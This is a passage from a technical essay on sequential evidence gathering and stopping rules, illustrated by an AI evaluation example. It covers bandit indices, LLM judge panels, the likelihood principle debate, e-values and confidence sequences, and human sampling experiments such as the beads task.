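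The rule is guaranteed to give the best order only when the prizes are independent. Suppose the new model can score 100 only if the established one scores 80, perhaps because it is built on the same technology, while each model's own probabilities stay the same. Trying the established model first now yields 71.0, compared with 70.4 for Weitzman's order, because the buyer can skip the new model if the established one scores 60.

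The rule can also fail if the buyer may adopt a model without trying it. In the original example, if the new model scores 40, a buyer following the rule would pay to try the established one. But the established model will score at least 60, so the buyer should adopt it without a trial and save the fee. With other numbers, the option to adopt an untried model can change which model the buyer should try first.

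A related rule covers sources that pay while one learns from them. In a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines, a player pulls one arm per round, receives its reward and learns something about it. The statistician John Gittins showed in the 1970s that the player can give each arm a number, now called its Gittins index, and always pull the arm with the highest one. If β is the discount factor per round and *r* the reward in round *t*, the index is the largest achievable value of

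E[Σ β^*t* *r*] / E[Σ β^*t*],

where both sums run until the player abandons the arm under the best stopping rule for it. Suppose β is 0.9 and an arm pays either 1 in every round or 0 in every round, with equal chances. The player tries it once and stays only if it pays. The index is then 5/5.5, or about 0.91, so the player should prefer this arm to one that certainly pays 0.9, even though its average reward is 0.5. The result requires independent arms that change only when the player pulls them.

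Unlike a player in a bandit problem, an evaluator deciding whether to release a system earns nothing from the tests themselves. Che and Mierendorff (2018), in *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention*, distinguish their problem from bandits in the same way, since their decision maker has to stop learning before collecting any payoff.

### Looking for confirmation or for contradiction

Che and Mierendorff model a decision maker who divides limited attention between looking for conclusive evidence of one state and looking for conclusive evidence of the other. For example, an evaluator checking whether a program is correct could look for a proof that it is or a bug that shows it isn't. In one of their numerical examples, a period of searching costs 0.125 and finds the evidence, if it exists, with probability 85%. The right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one −1.

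Suppose the evaluator is 70% sure that the program is correct and has only one day (one period) to search. Looking for a bug is better than looking for a proof. If the evaluator looks for a bug and finds none, the evaluator accepts the program. The probability of accepting a faulty program this way is 30% × 15%, or 4.5%. If the evaluator looks for a proof and finds none, the evaluator is only 26% sure that the program is correct and rejects it. The probability of rejecting a correct program this way is 70% × 15%, or 10.5%.

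With two days available, looking for a proof is now slightly better than looking for a bug, with an expected payoff of 0.793 against 0.785. The evaluator finds a proof on the first day with probability 59.5% and otherwise looks again on the second. This takes 1.4 days on average and cuts the error rate to 1.6%. If the evaluator instead looks for a bug and finds none on the first day, confidence rises to 94% and a second day of searching isn't worthwhile, so the error rate stays at 4.5%.

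The same trade-off between speed and accuracy appears in the full model, where time is continuous. When the cost of evidence is high, the decision maker should act at once. When the cost is moderate, the decision maker should act at once if nearly certain and otherwise look for evidence that would contradict the current belief. If none appears, confidence in that belief grows until the decision maker stops looking and acts. When the cost is low, the same rules apply except when the decision maker is quite unsure, and should then look for evidence that would confirm whichever state seems more likely. If none appears, the belief drifts back towards a central point, where the decision maker divides attention equally between the two states and waits for proof of either.

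In this model, people who start out unsure therefore decide slowly but are never wrong, while those who start out fairly confident decide faster and are sometimes wrong. In Wald's test with fixed boundaries, by contrast, the evaluator's initial belief has little effect on the reliability of the final verdict.

Chernoff's procedure would always recommend searching for confirmation here. A proof is possible if and only if the program is correct, so the information rate of that search is infinite when the program is correct. Che and Mierendorff's result shows that this advice, which is designed for long tests, can fail when the evaluator is close to stopping anyway. A quick check for a contradiction is then a better use of the time.

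The result may depend on evidence being conclusive. In *Optimal Sequential Decision with Limited Attention* (2016), an earlier set of slides, Che and Mierendorff also considered inconclusive evidence whose cost depends on how much it reduces uncertainty, measured by entropy. In their numerical exercises with that version, looking for confirmation was never best.

### Asking several language models

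An evaluator can also put the same yes-or-no question to several large language models (LLMs), for example whether a proposed solution to a mathematics problem is correct. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Heterogeneous LLMs* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives each model a price per query, a random delay, and two accuracies, one for when the true answer is yes and one for when it is no. The evaluator keeps asking until the probability of one answer reaches 1 − α, where α is the error tolerance, and tries to minimise the expected price of the queries plus a penalty that grows with the total waiting time.

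Their policy uses at most two models. The decision maker chooses them beforehand: one that can supply the required evidence at the lowest total cost if A is true, and one that can do so if B is true, counting both price and delay. The decision maker then queries the first model whenever the evidence so far favours A, and the second otherwise. As α goes to zero, the ratio of this policy's cost to the lowest possible cost approaches 1, however many models are available. The policy switches between models in the same way as between the expert and the automated judge, but also accounts for waiting time.

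When the error tolerance isn't tiny, the best policy can be much more complicated. Li and colleagues construct cases in which every optimal policy is very likely to use all the available models. As the evidence approaches a boundary, the decision maker wants a model whose next answer would be just strong enough to end the test, and that may be a different model at each step.

How much a second model saves depends on how different the two are. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, two models have the same price and average delay, but one provides five times as much information as the other when A is true, and the reverse holds when B is true. Using only one model costs three times as much as switching if the penalty is proportional to the waiting time, and thirteen times as much if the penalty grows with the square of the waiting time. The two graders in the running example complement each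 other much less, so in a long test, switching between them saves only about 5% compared with using the expert throughout.

Li and colleagues also find that when each answer is only slightly informative and the error tolerance is very small, a fixed batch needs about four times as many queries as asking one at a time and stopping early. In the running example, at 5% error rates, the batch of 89 tests was only about twice the average length of the sequential test.

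The theorems assume that answers are independent once the truth is fixed, even when they come from the same model. This is hard to believe when a model is asked repeatedly about one mathematical solution, and repeated runs of one test item raise the same problem. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and always repeats its first answer. A decision maker who starts from even odds and treats the answers as independent will be 98.5% confident in them after three, but the probability that they are right is still 80%.

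Li and colleagues' experiment does not test this assumption. They measured the accuracy, price and delay of 18 models on 1,084 university-level mathematics problems, each with a proposed solution to check. They then simulated the policy by drawing each answer independently at random, using the measured accuracies. At strict error tolerances, the two-model policy generally cost only a few percent more than a numerical benchmark that could use all 18 models. This supports the claim that two models are nearly enough if their errors are independent.

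### Copied judges

If two judges always give the same answer, the second answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 once the evaluator has seen the first, so it adds no information. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) applies this idea to choosing panels of LLM judges. The method runs every candidate judge on a small set of cases with known labels and measures how much adding each one reduces the risk of the panel chosen so far. Risk is the average squared gap between the panel's estimate and the correct label.

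A judge that adds almost nothing is a "copy", and the method drops it. A "complement" helps on all kinds of cases, and the evaluator includes it in the panel for every case. A "specialist" helps on one recognisable kind of case, and the evaluator uses it only for those. The method adds one judge at a time and stops when no remaining candidate reduces risk by more than a set threshold, normally 0.005.

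To test it, Zhu and colleagues added four exact copies of an existing judge to a pool of seven. One of their tasks was LLMBar, a benchmark in which judges choose the better of two answers to an instruction. Their method ignored the copies, so its risk stayed at 0.188 and it still made about 3.5 calls per case. A more traditional jury, which estimates how reliable each judge is and then weighs all the votes, counted the same opinion several times, so its risk rose from 0.206 to 0.286. It also made 11 calls per case instead of 7.

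The best method that called every judge still had lower risk than the selected panel in nine of the ten main comparisons, although the difference was sometimes tiny. Those methods made five to seven LLM calls per case, while the selected panels made between one and three and a half. Which is better depends on how much the evaluator loses from a wrong grade, and the threshold of 0.005 was not based on any such loss. The selected panels had lower risk than the best simpler panels of similar size in five settings, higher risk in three and the same risk in two. Three of the five settings with lower risk were on LLMBar, where the selected panels also made about one more call per case.

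The method adds judges one at a time, so it may stop too early when two judges are useful only together. Zhu and colleagues suggest searching over pairs or larger sets, which takes more computation. The small labelled set also causes errors. On LLMBar, raising the threshold to 0.020 cut the panel to two calls and lowered its risk, so some of the judges added at lower thresholds had probably made the panel worse. The specialists that Zhu and colleagues list as typical appeared in only five or six of ten random splits of the data.

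### Planning over groups of evidence

When evidence comes in a few large groups, a planner can avoid the one-at-a-time problem by checking every combination. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Acquisition and Stopping via Lattice Distillation*, do this for influenza monitoring. Their system always sees wastewater measurements and can buy four more groups of data, on emergency visits, hospital admissions, laboratory results and background reports. This gives only 16 possible subsets. For each past record, a planner starts with the full set and works backwards using

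*V*(*S*) = min { loss from stopping with *S*, lowest value over the remaining groups of [price of the group + *V*(*S* plus that group)] }.

This is a Bellman equation with subsets of evidence in place of probabilities, so the planner can choose a group that is useful only when combined with another group.

The planner, however, works on complete records, which include the contents of groups it has not yet bought. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a second model to imitate its choices using only the evidence bought so far. This imitation can fail. Suppose a group costs 0.1 and prevents a loss of 1 in 30% of cases that otherwise look the same. Buying it every time is worthwhile, since it prevents an average loss of 0.3. But the planner buys it only in the 30% of cases where it helps, so a model that copies the planner's most common choice will never buy it. Zhang and colleagues prove that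 imitation preserves the best choice under conditions that roughly require the cost differences between available actions to be similar across records that look alike.

On past influenza data, the trained system identified the phase of an epidemic with an F1 score of 0.983, where 1 is perfect, at an average cost of 2.18 times the price of the emergency-visit data. The best competing adaptive method scored 0.879 at 2.36 times that price. When Zhang and colleagues changed the prices and retrained only the purchasing rule, between 26% and 64% of its actions changed, while the F1 score stayed between 0.981 and 0.987.

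A much simpler policy came close. A model that always acquired only the emergency-visit data scored 0.964 at a cost of 1, and it was slightly better at predicting alerts. Another that always acquired all four groups of data scored only 0.936 at a cost of 4.1. A trained predictor can evidently do worse with more evidence, unlike the ideal reasoner in Good's theorem.

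## Whether the stopping rule changes what the evidence shows

Suppose two evaluators in the running example have the same record of 50 tests, in which the system failed twice, the second time on the last test. One evaluator had decided beforehand to run 50 tests. The other looked at each result as it came in and chose to stop after the 50th. Statisticians have argued since the 1950s over whether both may draw the same conclusion about the system.

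### One record, two p-values

The calculation requires a definite stopping rule, so suppose the second evaluator planned to test until the second failure. Both evaluators want to rule out that the system is bad, meaning it fails 10% of tests. The usual tool is the p-value, which here is the probability that a bad system would do at least as well as this one. For the first evaluator, this is the probability of two or fewer failures in 50 tests, which is 11.2%. For the second, it is the probability that the second failure takes at least 50 tests to appear, which is 3.7%. At the usual 5% threshold, the second evaluator can reject "bad" and the first cannot, although they have the same results.

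Let θ be the failure rate. Under the first plan, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, and two failures have probability 1,225 × θ²(1 − θ)⁴⁸, because there are 1,225 ways to place two failures among 50 tests. Under the second plan, the number of tests follows a negative binomial distribution, and stopping at test 50 has probability 49 × θ²(1 − θ)⁴⁸, because the last test must be a failure and the other failure can fall on any of the first 49. The constants cancel in the likelihood ratio, so under either plan the record is 0.42 times as probable from a bad system as from a safe one. An evaluator who began at even odds now thinks the system is bad with probability 30%. This is above the release threshold of 1/6, so both evaluators should hold the system back if they have to decide now.

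### The case for ignoring the stopping rule

According to the likelihood principle, two results carry the same evidence about an unknown quantity if their probabilities, as functions of that quantity, differ only by a constant factor. In *Sequential Medical Trials*, Anscombe (1963) argued that this principle should replace error rates in interpreting data. L. J. Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, recalled that he found the idea scandalous when George Barnard put it to him in 1952, but ten years later he could hardly see how anyone resisted it.

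For a Bayesian, the stopping rule does not change what the evidence shows, because Bayes' rule uses the data only through the likelihood ratio, and the stopping rule cancels out of that ratio. The cost-based version of Wald's test relies on the same fact. This holds only if the decision to stop depended on nothing but the recorded results. If the second evaluator stopped because a friend at the developer had hinted at a hidden fault, the decision to stop is also evidence.

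In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum tried to derive the principle from two premises that non-Bayesians also accept. Under the first, sufficiency, two results carry the same evidence if they have the same summary and that summary keeps everything in the data that is relevant to the unknown quantity. Under the second, conditionality, if a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, the evidence is the same as if the chosen experiment had been the only one available.

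The proof combines the two evaluators' plans into one experiment, in which a coin flip determines whether to run 50 tests or to test until the second failure. Conditionality implies that "heads, then the first evaluator's record" carries the same evidence as that record alone, and likewise for "tails" and the second evaluator's record. The likelihoods of these two results are proportional within the combined experiment, so a sufficient summary can give them the same value. Sufficiency then implies that the two results carry the same evidence, and therefore that the two evaluators' records do too.

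The philosopher Deborah Mayo criticized this proof in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (2013). She argued that the sufficiency step discards the information about which experiment produced the data, while the conditionality step requires keeping it. One statistician replied, in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014), that she had confused Birnbaum's conditionality principle with David Cox's. Another discussant thought she had misunderstood the proof, which never makes the evidence depend on an experiment nobody ran.

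Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, raised a different objection, arguing that the theorem leaves out a needed hypothesis and that, with it added, the result depends on a known flaw in conditionality. The flaw is that an experiment can contain several features that behave like the coin, and conditioning on different ones can give conflicting answers. A third contribution to the discussion of Mayo's paper cites a repair that James Durbin proposed in 1970, which allows conditioning only on features that remain in the most compact sufficient summary. This excludes the coin, so Birnbaum's proof no longer works. Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, reviewed both Evans's and Mayo's criticisms and still considered the proof correct.

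The proof seems logically sound, and the choice is whether to accept conditionality in Birnbaum's broad form. A non-Bayesian can reasonably reject it. The choice matters little to Bayesians, because they reach the same conclusion from conditional probability.

### Repeated looks and false alarms

Opponents of the principle judge a procedure by how often it goes wrong. An evaluator who tests a true hypothesis once at the 5% level will wrongly reject it 5% of the time. An evaluator who tests it again after every few results, and stops as soon as a test is significant, has more chances to wrongly reject it.

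Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how repeated looks at the data affect the false alarm rate for binomial, normal and exponential data. With normal data and equally spaced looks, the false alarm rate of a nominal 5% test rises to roughly 14% at five looks and 19% at ten. Numerical integration confirms these figures, giving 14.2% and 19.3%. The rates would be 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% and 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% if the looks were independent, but they are lower because later looks reuse the earlier data. For the binomial case, R-bloggers' *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) ran 10,000 simulations and matched nearly all the published values to the first significant figure.

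In the running example, an evaluator who checks the p-value after every test can clear a system after 29 tests without a failure, 46 with one, 61 with two, 76 with three or 89 with four. Together, these stopping points give an 11.5% chance of clearing a bad system within 89 tests. With no limit on the number of tests, the evaluator is certain to clear it eventually.

Researchers often check for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous poll of over 2,000 psychologists, in which 56% admitted to doing this.

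Savage's side objects that a p-value makes the evidence depend on what the experimenter privately intended. *Who is allowed to cheat?* (2013), a post on Mayo's blog Error Statistics, answers that the stopping rule changes what the test can detect, regardless of anyone's state of mind. This seems right about p-values, because someone who reads "p = 0.04" as a limit on false alarms needs to know how often the evaluator looked at the data.

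A traditional remedy is to plan the looks at the data in advance and use a stricter threshold at each one. With ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% at each brings the overall false alarm rate back to 5%, according to *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, on the medical history site James Lind Library. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) describes alpha spending, a related method for clinical trials that divides the allowed false alarm rate among the looks.

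### Can a Bayesian be led to a foregone conclusion?

With two definite hypotheses and a proper prior (one that sums to 1), an evaluator cannot be sure of pushing the posterior to a chosen value, however long they keep testing. If they could be sure of this, repeated looks would be a problem for Bayesians too.

Suppose a developer starts from even odds and keeps testing until the probability of "safe" reaches 95%, which takes a likelihood ratio of 19. By the reasoning behind Wald's boundaries, a bad system is at most one-nineteenth as likely to reach that threshold as a safe one, so a developer with a bad system has at most a 5.3% chance of reaching it, however long testing continues.

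It is hard to force a false rejection of a precise hypothesis that has its own share of the prior. Lindley (1957) showed that a result can be significant at the 5% level and still leave the tested hypothesis with a posterior of 95%. For example, suppose one hypothesis puts the mean of some measurements at exactly zero, the other gives it a standard normal prior, and the two start out equally likely. A result that only just reaches significance after 10,000 observations leaves "exactly zero" with a probability of about 94%. An evaluator who keeps collecting data will eventually get p < 0.05, but a Bayesian reader will not take that alone as strong evidence against the hypothesis.

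The protection weakens with improper priors, which spread belief over an infinite range and do not add up to 1. Suppose an evaluator compares two AI models using a flat prior on the difference between their average scores. The posterior probability that the first model is better reaches 97.5% when its lead reaches 1.96 standard errors. Even if the models are equal, an evaluator who keeps collecting data will eventually see a lead that large.

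A proper prior does not prevent this if it gives no weight to exact equality. Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint* explains that a Bayes factor comparing only the two directions keeps fluctuating, as a p-value does, when the true effect is zero. (A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio that may average each hypothesis's likelihood over several possible values, weighted by a prior.) This does not contradict the 1-in-19 bound, because an evaluator with such a prior assigns exact equality zero probability. But a reader who suspects that the two "models" are one product under two names does not share that prior and should not accept the resulting posterior.

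When the hypotheses are definite, as in the running example, readers can easily use their own priors. If the evaluator reports a likelihood ratio of 19 in favour of "safe", a reader who began 90% sure the system was bad ends up 68% sure it is safe. Evaluators who expect sceptical readers should therefore publish the ratio as well as the posterior.

### Priors that nobody believes

De Heide and Grünwald (2017) discuss this difficulty further in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*. They first repeated a simulation by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, which drew the true effect from the prior, generated data, and stopped when the posterior odds reached 10 to 1 or the sample reached 25. Cases with posterior odds of 3.5 to 1, for example, came from the favoured hypothesis 3.5 times as often as from the other. Stopping early did not affect this match, which statisticians call calibration.

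They then fixed the true effect at one reasonable value. In their example, a new fertiliser raises the average height of wheat from 1 metre to 1.3 metres. With a fixed sample size, the posterior odds were slightly off. With early stopping, they were much further off, and on average the odds were too high when sampling stopped.

A Bayesian can answer that calibration is supposed to hold on average over the prior, so testing it at one chosen value is unfair. This is a good answer for someone who believes the prior, but researchers often pick priors for convenience. De Heide and Grünwald note that a popular default, the standard Cauchy distribution, would assign a probability of more than 1 in 20 to a new fertiliser adding at least 6 metres to corn that normally grows to 2 metres.

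Another default prior for a failure rate, due to Harold Jeffreys, assigns a probability of about 12.8% to rates within one percentage point of 0% or 100%, and only 1.3% to rates between 49% and 51%. Anyone who believed this prior should accept a bet that wins 11 cents if the rate is in the first group and loses a dollar if it is in the second. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who use this prior, and most refused the bet. An evaluator of AI systems might well accept it, since these systems often have failure rates near zero.

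Worse, Jeffreys' prior changes with the stopping rule. The evaluator who planned 50 tests and the one who waited for the second failure would start from different priors and get average failure rates of 4.9% and 4.0% from identical records. Using this "objective" prior would therefore violate the likelihood principle that Bayesians defend.

De Heide and Grünwald accept that a person who really believes the prior can stop collecting data at any time. They add that personal probabilities are vague, as Savage admitted, so even this person should check how much the answer depends on the prior, and that stopping early increases this dependence. Sanborn, Hills and colleagues (2014) also agree that Bayes factors keep their meaning under any stopping rule, but point out that the rule still influences which data the researcher collects.

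So the two evaluators at the start may draw the same conclusion if they are asking how probable it is that this system is bad and they share a prior they believe. If one of them also promises that the method will clear at most 5% of bad systems, the stopping rule matters, unless the method stays within that limit under every stopping rule.

### Evidence as a bettor's winnings

Such methods exist, and the easiest way to understand them is through gambling. Imagine a bettor who doubts that the system is bad and starts with 1 unit of money. Before each test, the bettor stakes everything on a ticket that pays the likelihood ratio of "safe" to "bad". A pass multiplies the bettor's wealth by 0.98/0.90, or 1.089, and a failure multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. If the system is bad, the average multiplier is

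0.9 × 1.089 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1,

so the game is fair and the bettor cannot expect a profit. A bettor who gets rich anyway has evidence that the system is not bad. The same bets also work against every failure rate above 10%, because the average multiplier is then below 1.

Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2019), in *Safe Testing*, call the bettor's final wealth an e-value. In general, an e-value is any non-negative measure of evidence against a hypothesis whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Here is a run in which the system fails only the seventh test:

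| After test | Failures so far | Wealth (e-value against "bad") |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 36 | 1 | 3.9 |
| 55 | 1 | 19.9 |
| 56 | 1 | 21.6 |

In 1939, the French mathematician Jean Ville showed that if the hypothesis is true, the probability that the bettor's wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. The evaluator can therefore reject "bad" at the 5% level once the wealth reaches 1/0.05, or 20.

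To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching 20 units, or after *n* tests if that never happens. Because the game is fair, the bettor's expected wealth on stopping is 1. Wealth can't be negative, so this expected wealth is at least 20 times the probability of reaching 20. That probability is therefore at most 1/20. This bound holds for every *n*, so it also holds for a bettor who sets no limit on the number of tests.

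In the run above, the evaluator can therefore reject "bad" after test 56, despite checking the results after every test and having no plan for when to stop. This is Wald's test with only one boundary, so the evaluator needs some other reason to stop testing if the wealth never reaches it. An evaluator who starts from even odds and follows the cost-based rule should continue until the wealth reaches about 90.

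Another advantage is that e-values from successive studies can be multiplied. If one laboratory gets an e-value of 4, and a second laboratory runs its own tests because that result looks promising and gets an e-value of 6, the combined e-value is 24 and the false alarm guarantee still holds. Grünwald and colleagues named this optional continuation, and ordinary p-values do not allow it.

If the tested hypothesis specifies a single probability distribution, every Bayes factor against it is an e-value, so the Bayesian and the bettor calculate the same number. Most Bayes factors are not e-values when the hypothesis allows many distributions, although Grünwald and colleagues prove that suitable priors can produce one. In *A discussion of the paper "Safe testing"*, Bon and Robert (2024) object as Bayesians that a product of several such e-values no longer behaves like a coherent Bayes factor.

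The guarantee allows for any stopping rule, but it doesn't protect against other kinds of cheating. Ramdas and colleagues warn that a statistician who tries many betting strategies on the same data and reports the most profitable one has only replaced "p-hacking" with "e-hacking". The bettor must place each bet before seeing the result. If an evaluator's wealth peaked at 30 and fell back to 5, the evaluator may still reject the hypothesis at the 5% level, because Ville's inequality covers the whole run. However, the evaluator may not report 30 as the e-value.

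### What the freedom to stop costs

An evaluator who fixed the sample size in advance could have rejected "bad" after 46 tests with one failure, while the bettor needed 56. With no failures, the evaluator would need 29 tests and the bettor 36. A bolder bettor could also finish in 29 by betting that the system never fails, but the first failure would then take all the bettor's money, and no later passes could win it back. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and advise against it.

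A bettor's wealth grows fastest in the long run when each bet maximises the expected logarithm of its multiplier, and the likelihood ratio does this if the system's true failure rate is 2%. The bettor's wealth then reaches 20 in about 59 tests on average, fewer than the 89 in the fixed batch. But if the system fails more than about 5% of the time, these bets lose money in the long run, even if the system is better than "bad". A bettor unsure of the true rate can spread the starting money over several alternatives, but the wealth then grows more slowly.

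Evaluators who want to publish an estimate can use a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with, say, 95% probability. To build one, imagine a separate bettor against every possible value. The interval at any moment contains the values whose bettors have not yet reached 20. For normal data with standard deviation σ, Ramdas and colleagues give the interval after *t* observations as the average plus or minus

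σ √[ (*t*ρ² + 1)/(*t*²ρ²) × ln((*t*ρ² + 1)/α²) ],

where ρ is a number that the evaluator sets in advance.

When σ and ρ are both 1, the 95% margin after 100 observations is 0.33, compared with 0.20 for an ordinary interval at a fixed sample size. After 10,000 observations it is 0.039, compared with 0.020. Choosing ρ to suit a particular sample size reduces the margin at that size to about 1.55 times the ordinary one, but matching the ordinary margin would still take about 2.4 times as many observations.

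The formula still applies to pass-or-fail results with σ set to 0.5, the largest value they can have, but the margin after 1,000 tests is then 5.7 percentage points. For a system that fails 2% of the time, an ordinary interval after the same number of tests has a margin of only 0.9 points. Much of that gap comes from assuming the largest possible spread. An evaluator can therefore narrow it with the betting methods that Ramdas and colleagues describe for bounded data, which adapt to the spread in the results.

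## How much evidence people gather in laboratory tasks

An evaluator who knows the cost of evidence and the loss from each mistake can calculate when to stop gathering it. Since the 1960s, psychologists and economists have designed small tasks in which they set the cost and the losses, so that they can compare how much evidence people gather with how much they would gather under the policy with the highest expected payoff. People who gather more than they would under that policy are over-sampling, and those who gather less are under-sampling.

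### The beads task

In the beads task, also called the urn task, the subject sees two jars of coloured beads. In a 60/40 version, one jar is 60% pink and 40% blue, and the other is the reverse. The experimenter secretly picks a jar and draws beads from it one at a time. After each bead, the subject either guesses which jar it is or asks for another bead, usually up to a limit of 20. The experimenter records how many beads the subject sees before deciding.

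In many studies, drawing beads carries no penalty and a right answer earns nothing, so there is no optimal number of draws. Ermakova, Gileadi and colleagues (2019), in *Cost Evaluation During Decision-Making in Patients at Early Stages of Psychosis*, replaced the beads with fish from two lakes. In one block of trials, participants won 100 points for a right answer, lost 100 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for each fish after the first.

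Let *q* be the share of the main colour in each lake, and let *d* be the lead, meaning how many more fish of one colour than of the other have appeared. The lake that matches the leading colour is then the right one with probability

*P* = *q*^*d* / [*q*^*d* + (1 − *q*)^*d*].

The subject has to compare two values:

value of naming that lake = 100*P* − 100(1 − *P*),

value of another fish = −5 + E[*V*(next state)].

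*V* is the larger of the two values in the next state, so this is again the Bellman equation of Wald's problem. The limit is 20 fish, and after the twentieth the subject can only name a lake, so the calculation starts there and works backwards.

If every draw deducts the same number of points and the number of draws is unlimited, the best policy is to stop once one option leads by a fixed number of draws, *k*. By Wald's identity, the average number of draws is then *k*(2*P* − 1)/(2*q* − 1), where *P* is the probability that the leading option is correct. The figures in the table are for a deduction of 5 points per draw and leave out the limit of 20 draws, which hardly matters at that deduction.

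| Stop at a lead of | 60/40: average draws | 60/40: right answers | 60/40: net points | 80/20: average draws | 80/20: right answers | 80/20: net points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 60% | 15.0 | 1.0 | 80% | 55.0 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 69% | 19.2 | 2.9 | 94% | 73.5 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 77% | 13.6 | 4.8 | 98% | 72.7 |

A lead of two is best in both cases. The player with the 60/40 lakes should accept being wrong three times in ten, because being more accurate would take too many fish. On the sequences Ermakova and colleagues showed their subjects, the ideal player drew 3.5 fish on average in this block. It drew all 20 when fish were free, and only one in a block where each fish cost 5 points more than the one before.

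The stopping point depends on the deduction for each piece of evidence as a share of the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer. Averbeck (2015), in *Theory of Choice in Bandit, Information Sampling and Foraging Tasks*, calculated a 60/40 example with a limit of 12 beads, where a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one nothing. On the same sequence of beads, the ideal player decided after 11 beads when the deduction was 0.005 per bead and after 2 when it was 0.025. The larger deduction is 2.5% of the difference in reward, the same share as 5 points in the fish task, where right and wrong answers differ by 200 points.

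### Opening boxes in a grid

The Information Sampling Task replaces the jars with a grid of 25 covered boxes. Each box hides one of two colours, and the subject has to say which colour fills more of the grid. *Reflection impulsivity in binge drinking* (Banca, Lange and colleagues, 2015) used the task's two standard conditions. In one, a right answer earned 100 points however many boxes the subject had opened. In the other, the prize started at 250 points and fell by 10 with every box opened. The experimenter records how many boxes the subject opened and the probability of being right when they decided.

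If opening boxes carries no charge, the subject should continue until 13 boxes show the same colour, when the majority colour is certain. With a charge, the best stopping point depends on how the subject thinks the experimenter filled the grid. Suppose five open boxes show four yellow and one blue. If each hidden box is equally likely to be yellow or blue, the probability that yellow is the majority is 75%. If every possible number of yellow boxes was equally likely at the start, it is 92%. Stopping here may look rash under the first assumption and careful under the second, so a researcher should tell subjects how the grids are filled before calling anyone impulsive.

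### When people over-sample and when they under-sample

In 1966, Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards ran one of the earliest experiments. Their subjects had to find out which of two lights came on more often. On each trial, a subject could either watch the lights or bet on one of them without seeing the result. Subjects weren't charged for watching, but it used up a trial on which they could have bet. The best plan was to watch for a while and then bet on the more frequent light every time, but subjects watched much more than that plan required. *Active information sampling in health and disease* (Attaallah, Petitet and Husain, 2025), a review of this research, connects the extra watching with conservatism, the tendency to revise one's beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires. This tendency leads people to want more observations because they learn too little from each one.

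More recent experiments vary the cost of evidence directly. In *Autistic traits influence the strategic diversity of information sampling*, Lu, Yi and Zhang (2019) gave 104 young adults a beads task with two kinds of jar, 60/40 and 80/20, and three costs per bead, 0, 0.1 and 0.4 points. Each subject played 288 rounds and could draw up to 20 beads per round. A right answer earned 10 points minus the cost of the beads, and a wrong one earned nothing. Subjects drew fewer beads when each bead cost more or was more informative, as they should. Compared with the number that would maximize expected gain, they drew too few at 0 and 0.1 points and too many at 0.4. Their choices still earned 94% of the highest expected gain on average.

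That 94% is less impressive than it sounds because the payoff hardly changes near the best number of beads. With 60/40 jars and a price of 0.1, the best fixed number is 13 beads, which earns 6.71 points on average. A subject who buys only seven, about half as many, still averages 6.60 points, a loss of less than 2%.

The benchmark is also a problem, because Lu and colleagues compared subjects with the best *fixed* number of beads, while subjects saw the colours as they came and could stop when one was clearly ahead. With 60/40 jars at 0.4 points a bead, the best fixed number is one, which earns 5.76 points. A player who waits until one colour leads by two uses 3.8 beads on average and earns 5.86. With 80/20 jars at 0.1 points a bead, the best fixed number is seven, which earns 8.99. A player who stops when one colour leads by three uses only 4.8 beads on average and earns 9.37. Compared with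 the fixed number, the player at 0.4 points draws too many beads and the player at 0.1 points draws too few, yet both earn more than the benchmark. Some of the over- and under-sampling that Lu and colleagues found may therefore be good play. Even when beads are free, a subject who has seen ten pink and two blue loses nothing by stopping, because the eight remaining beads could at most produce a tie.

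An experiment by Mordechai Juni, Todd Gureckis and Laurence Maloney (2016) doesn't have this problem. Subjects tried to touch a hidden circle on a screen. They could buy dots scattered at random around its centre, and each dot lowered the prize for a hit. If the dots have standard deviation σ in each direction and the circle has radius *r*, a subject with a steady hand who aims at the average of *n* dots hits the circle with probability

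1 − exp(−*nr*²/2σ²).

The best number of dots to buy is fixed in advance, because only the number of dots matters, not where they fall. Subjects bought too many dots in one of two price conditions and about the right number in the other. They also kept buying when the dots were widely spread, though an ideal player would ignore the spread. Juni and colleagues suggested that subjects had not fully learned how far the dots usually scatter.

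Later studies mostly agree that people take too many samples when the price is high. In *Hyperreactivity to uncertainty is a key feature of subjective cognitive impairment*, healthy subjects over-sampled when samples were expensive and under-sampled when they were cheap, within the same task. Both the patients and the healthy subjects in *The role of the human hippocampus in decision-making under uncertainty* over-sampled at the high price. Attaallah and colleagues conclude that, across the field, people tend to over-sample when a task has an explicit charge, especially a high one, and to under-sample when evidence is free or nearly free.

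The economists Descamps, Massoni and Page (2025), in *Learning to hesitate*, tested people on a version of Wald's problem. Subjects were unsure how much their options were worth and could choose at once or wait and learn more. They gathered too much information when they needed little and not enough when they needed a lot. An earlier version of the paper (Descamps, Massoni and Page, 2019) reported that subjects lost between 10% and 25% of what they could have earned, and came closer to the best strategy with practice.

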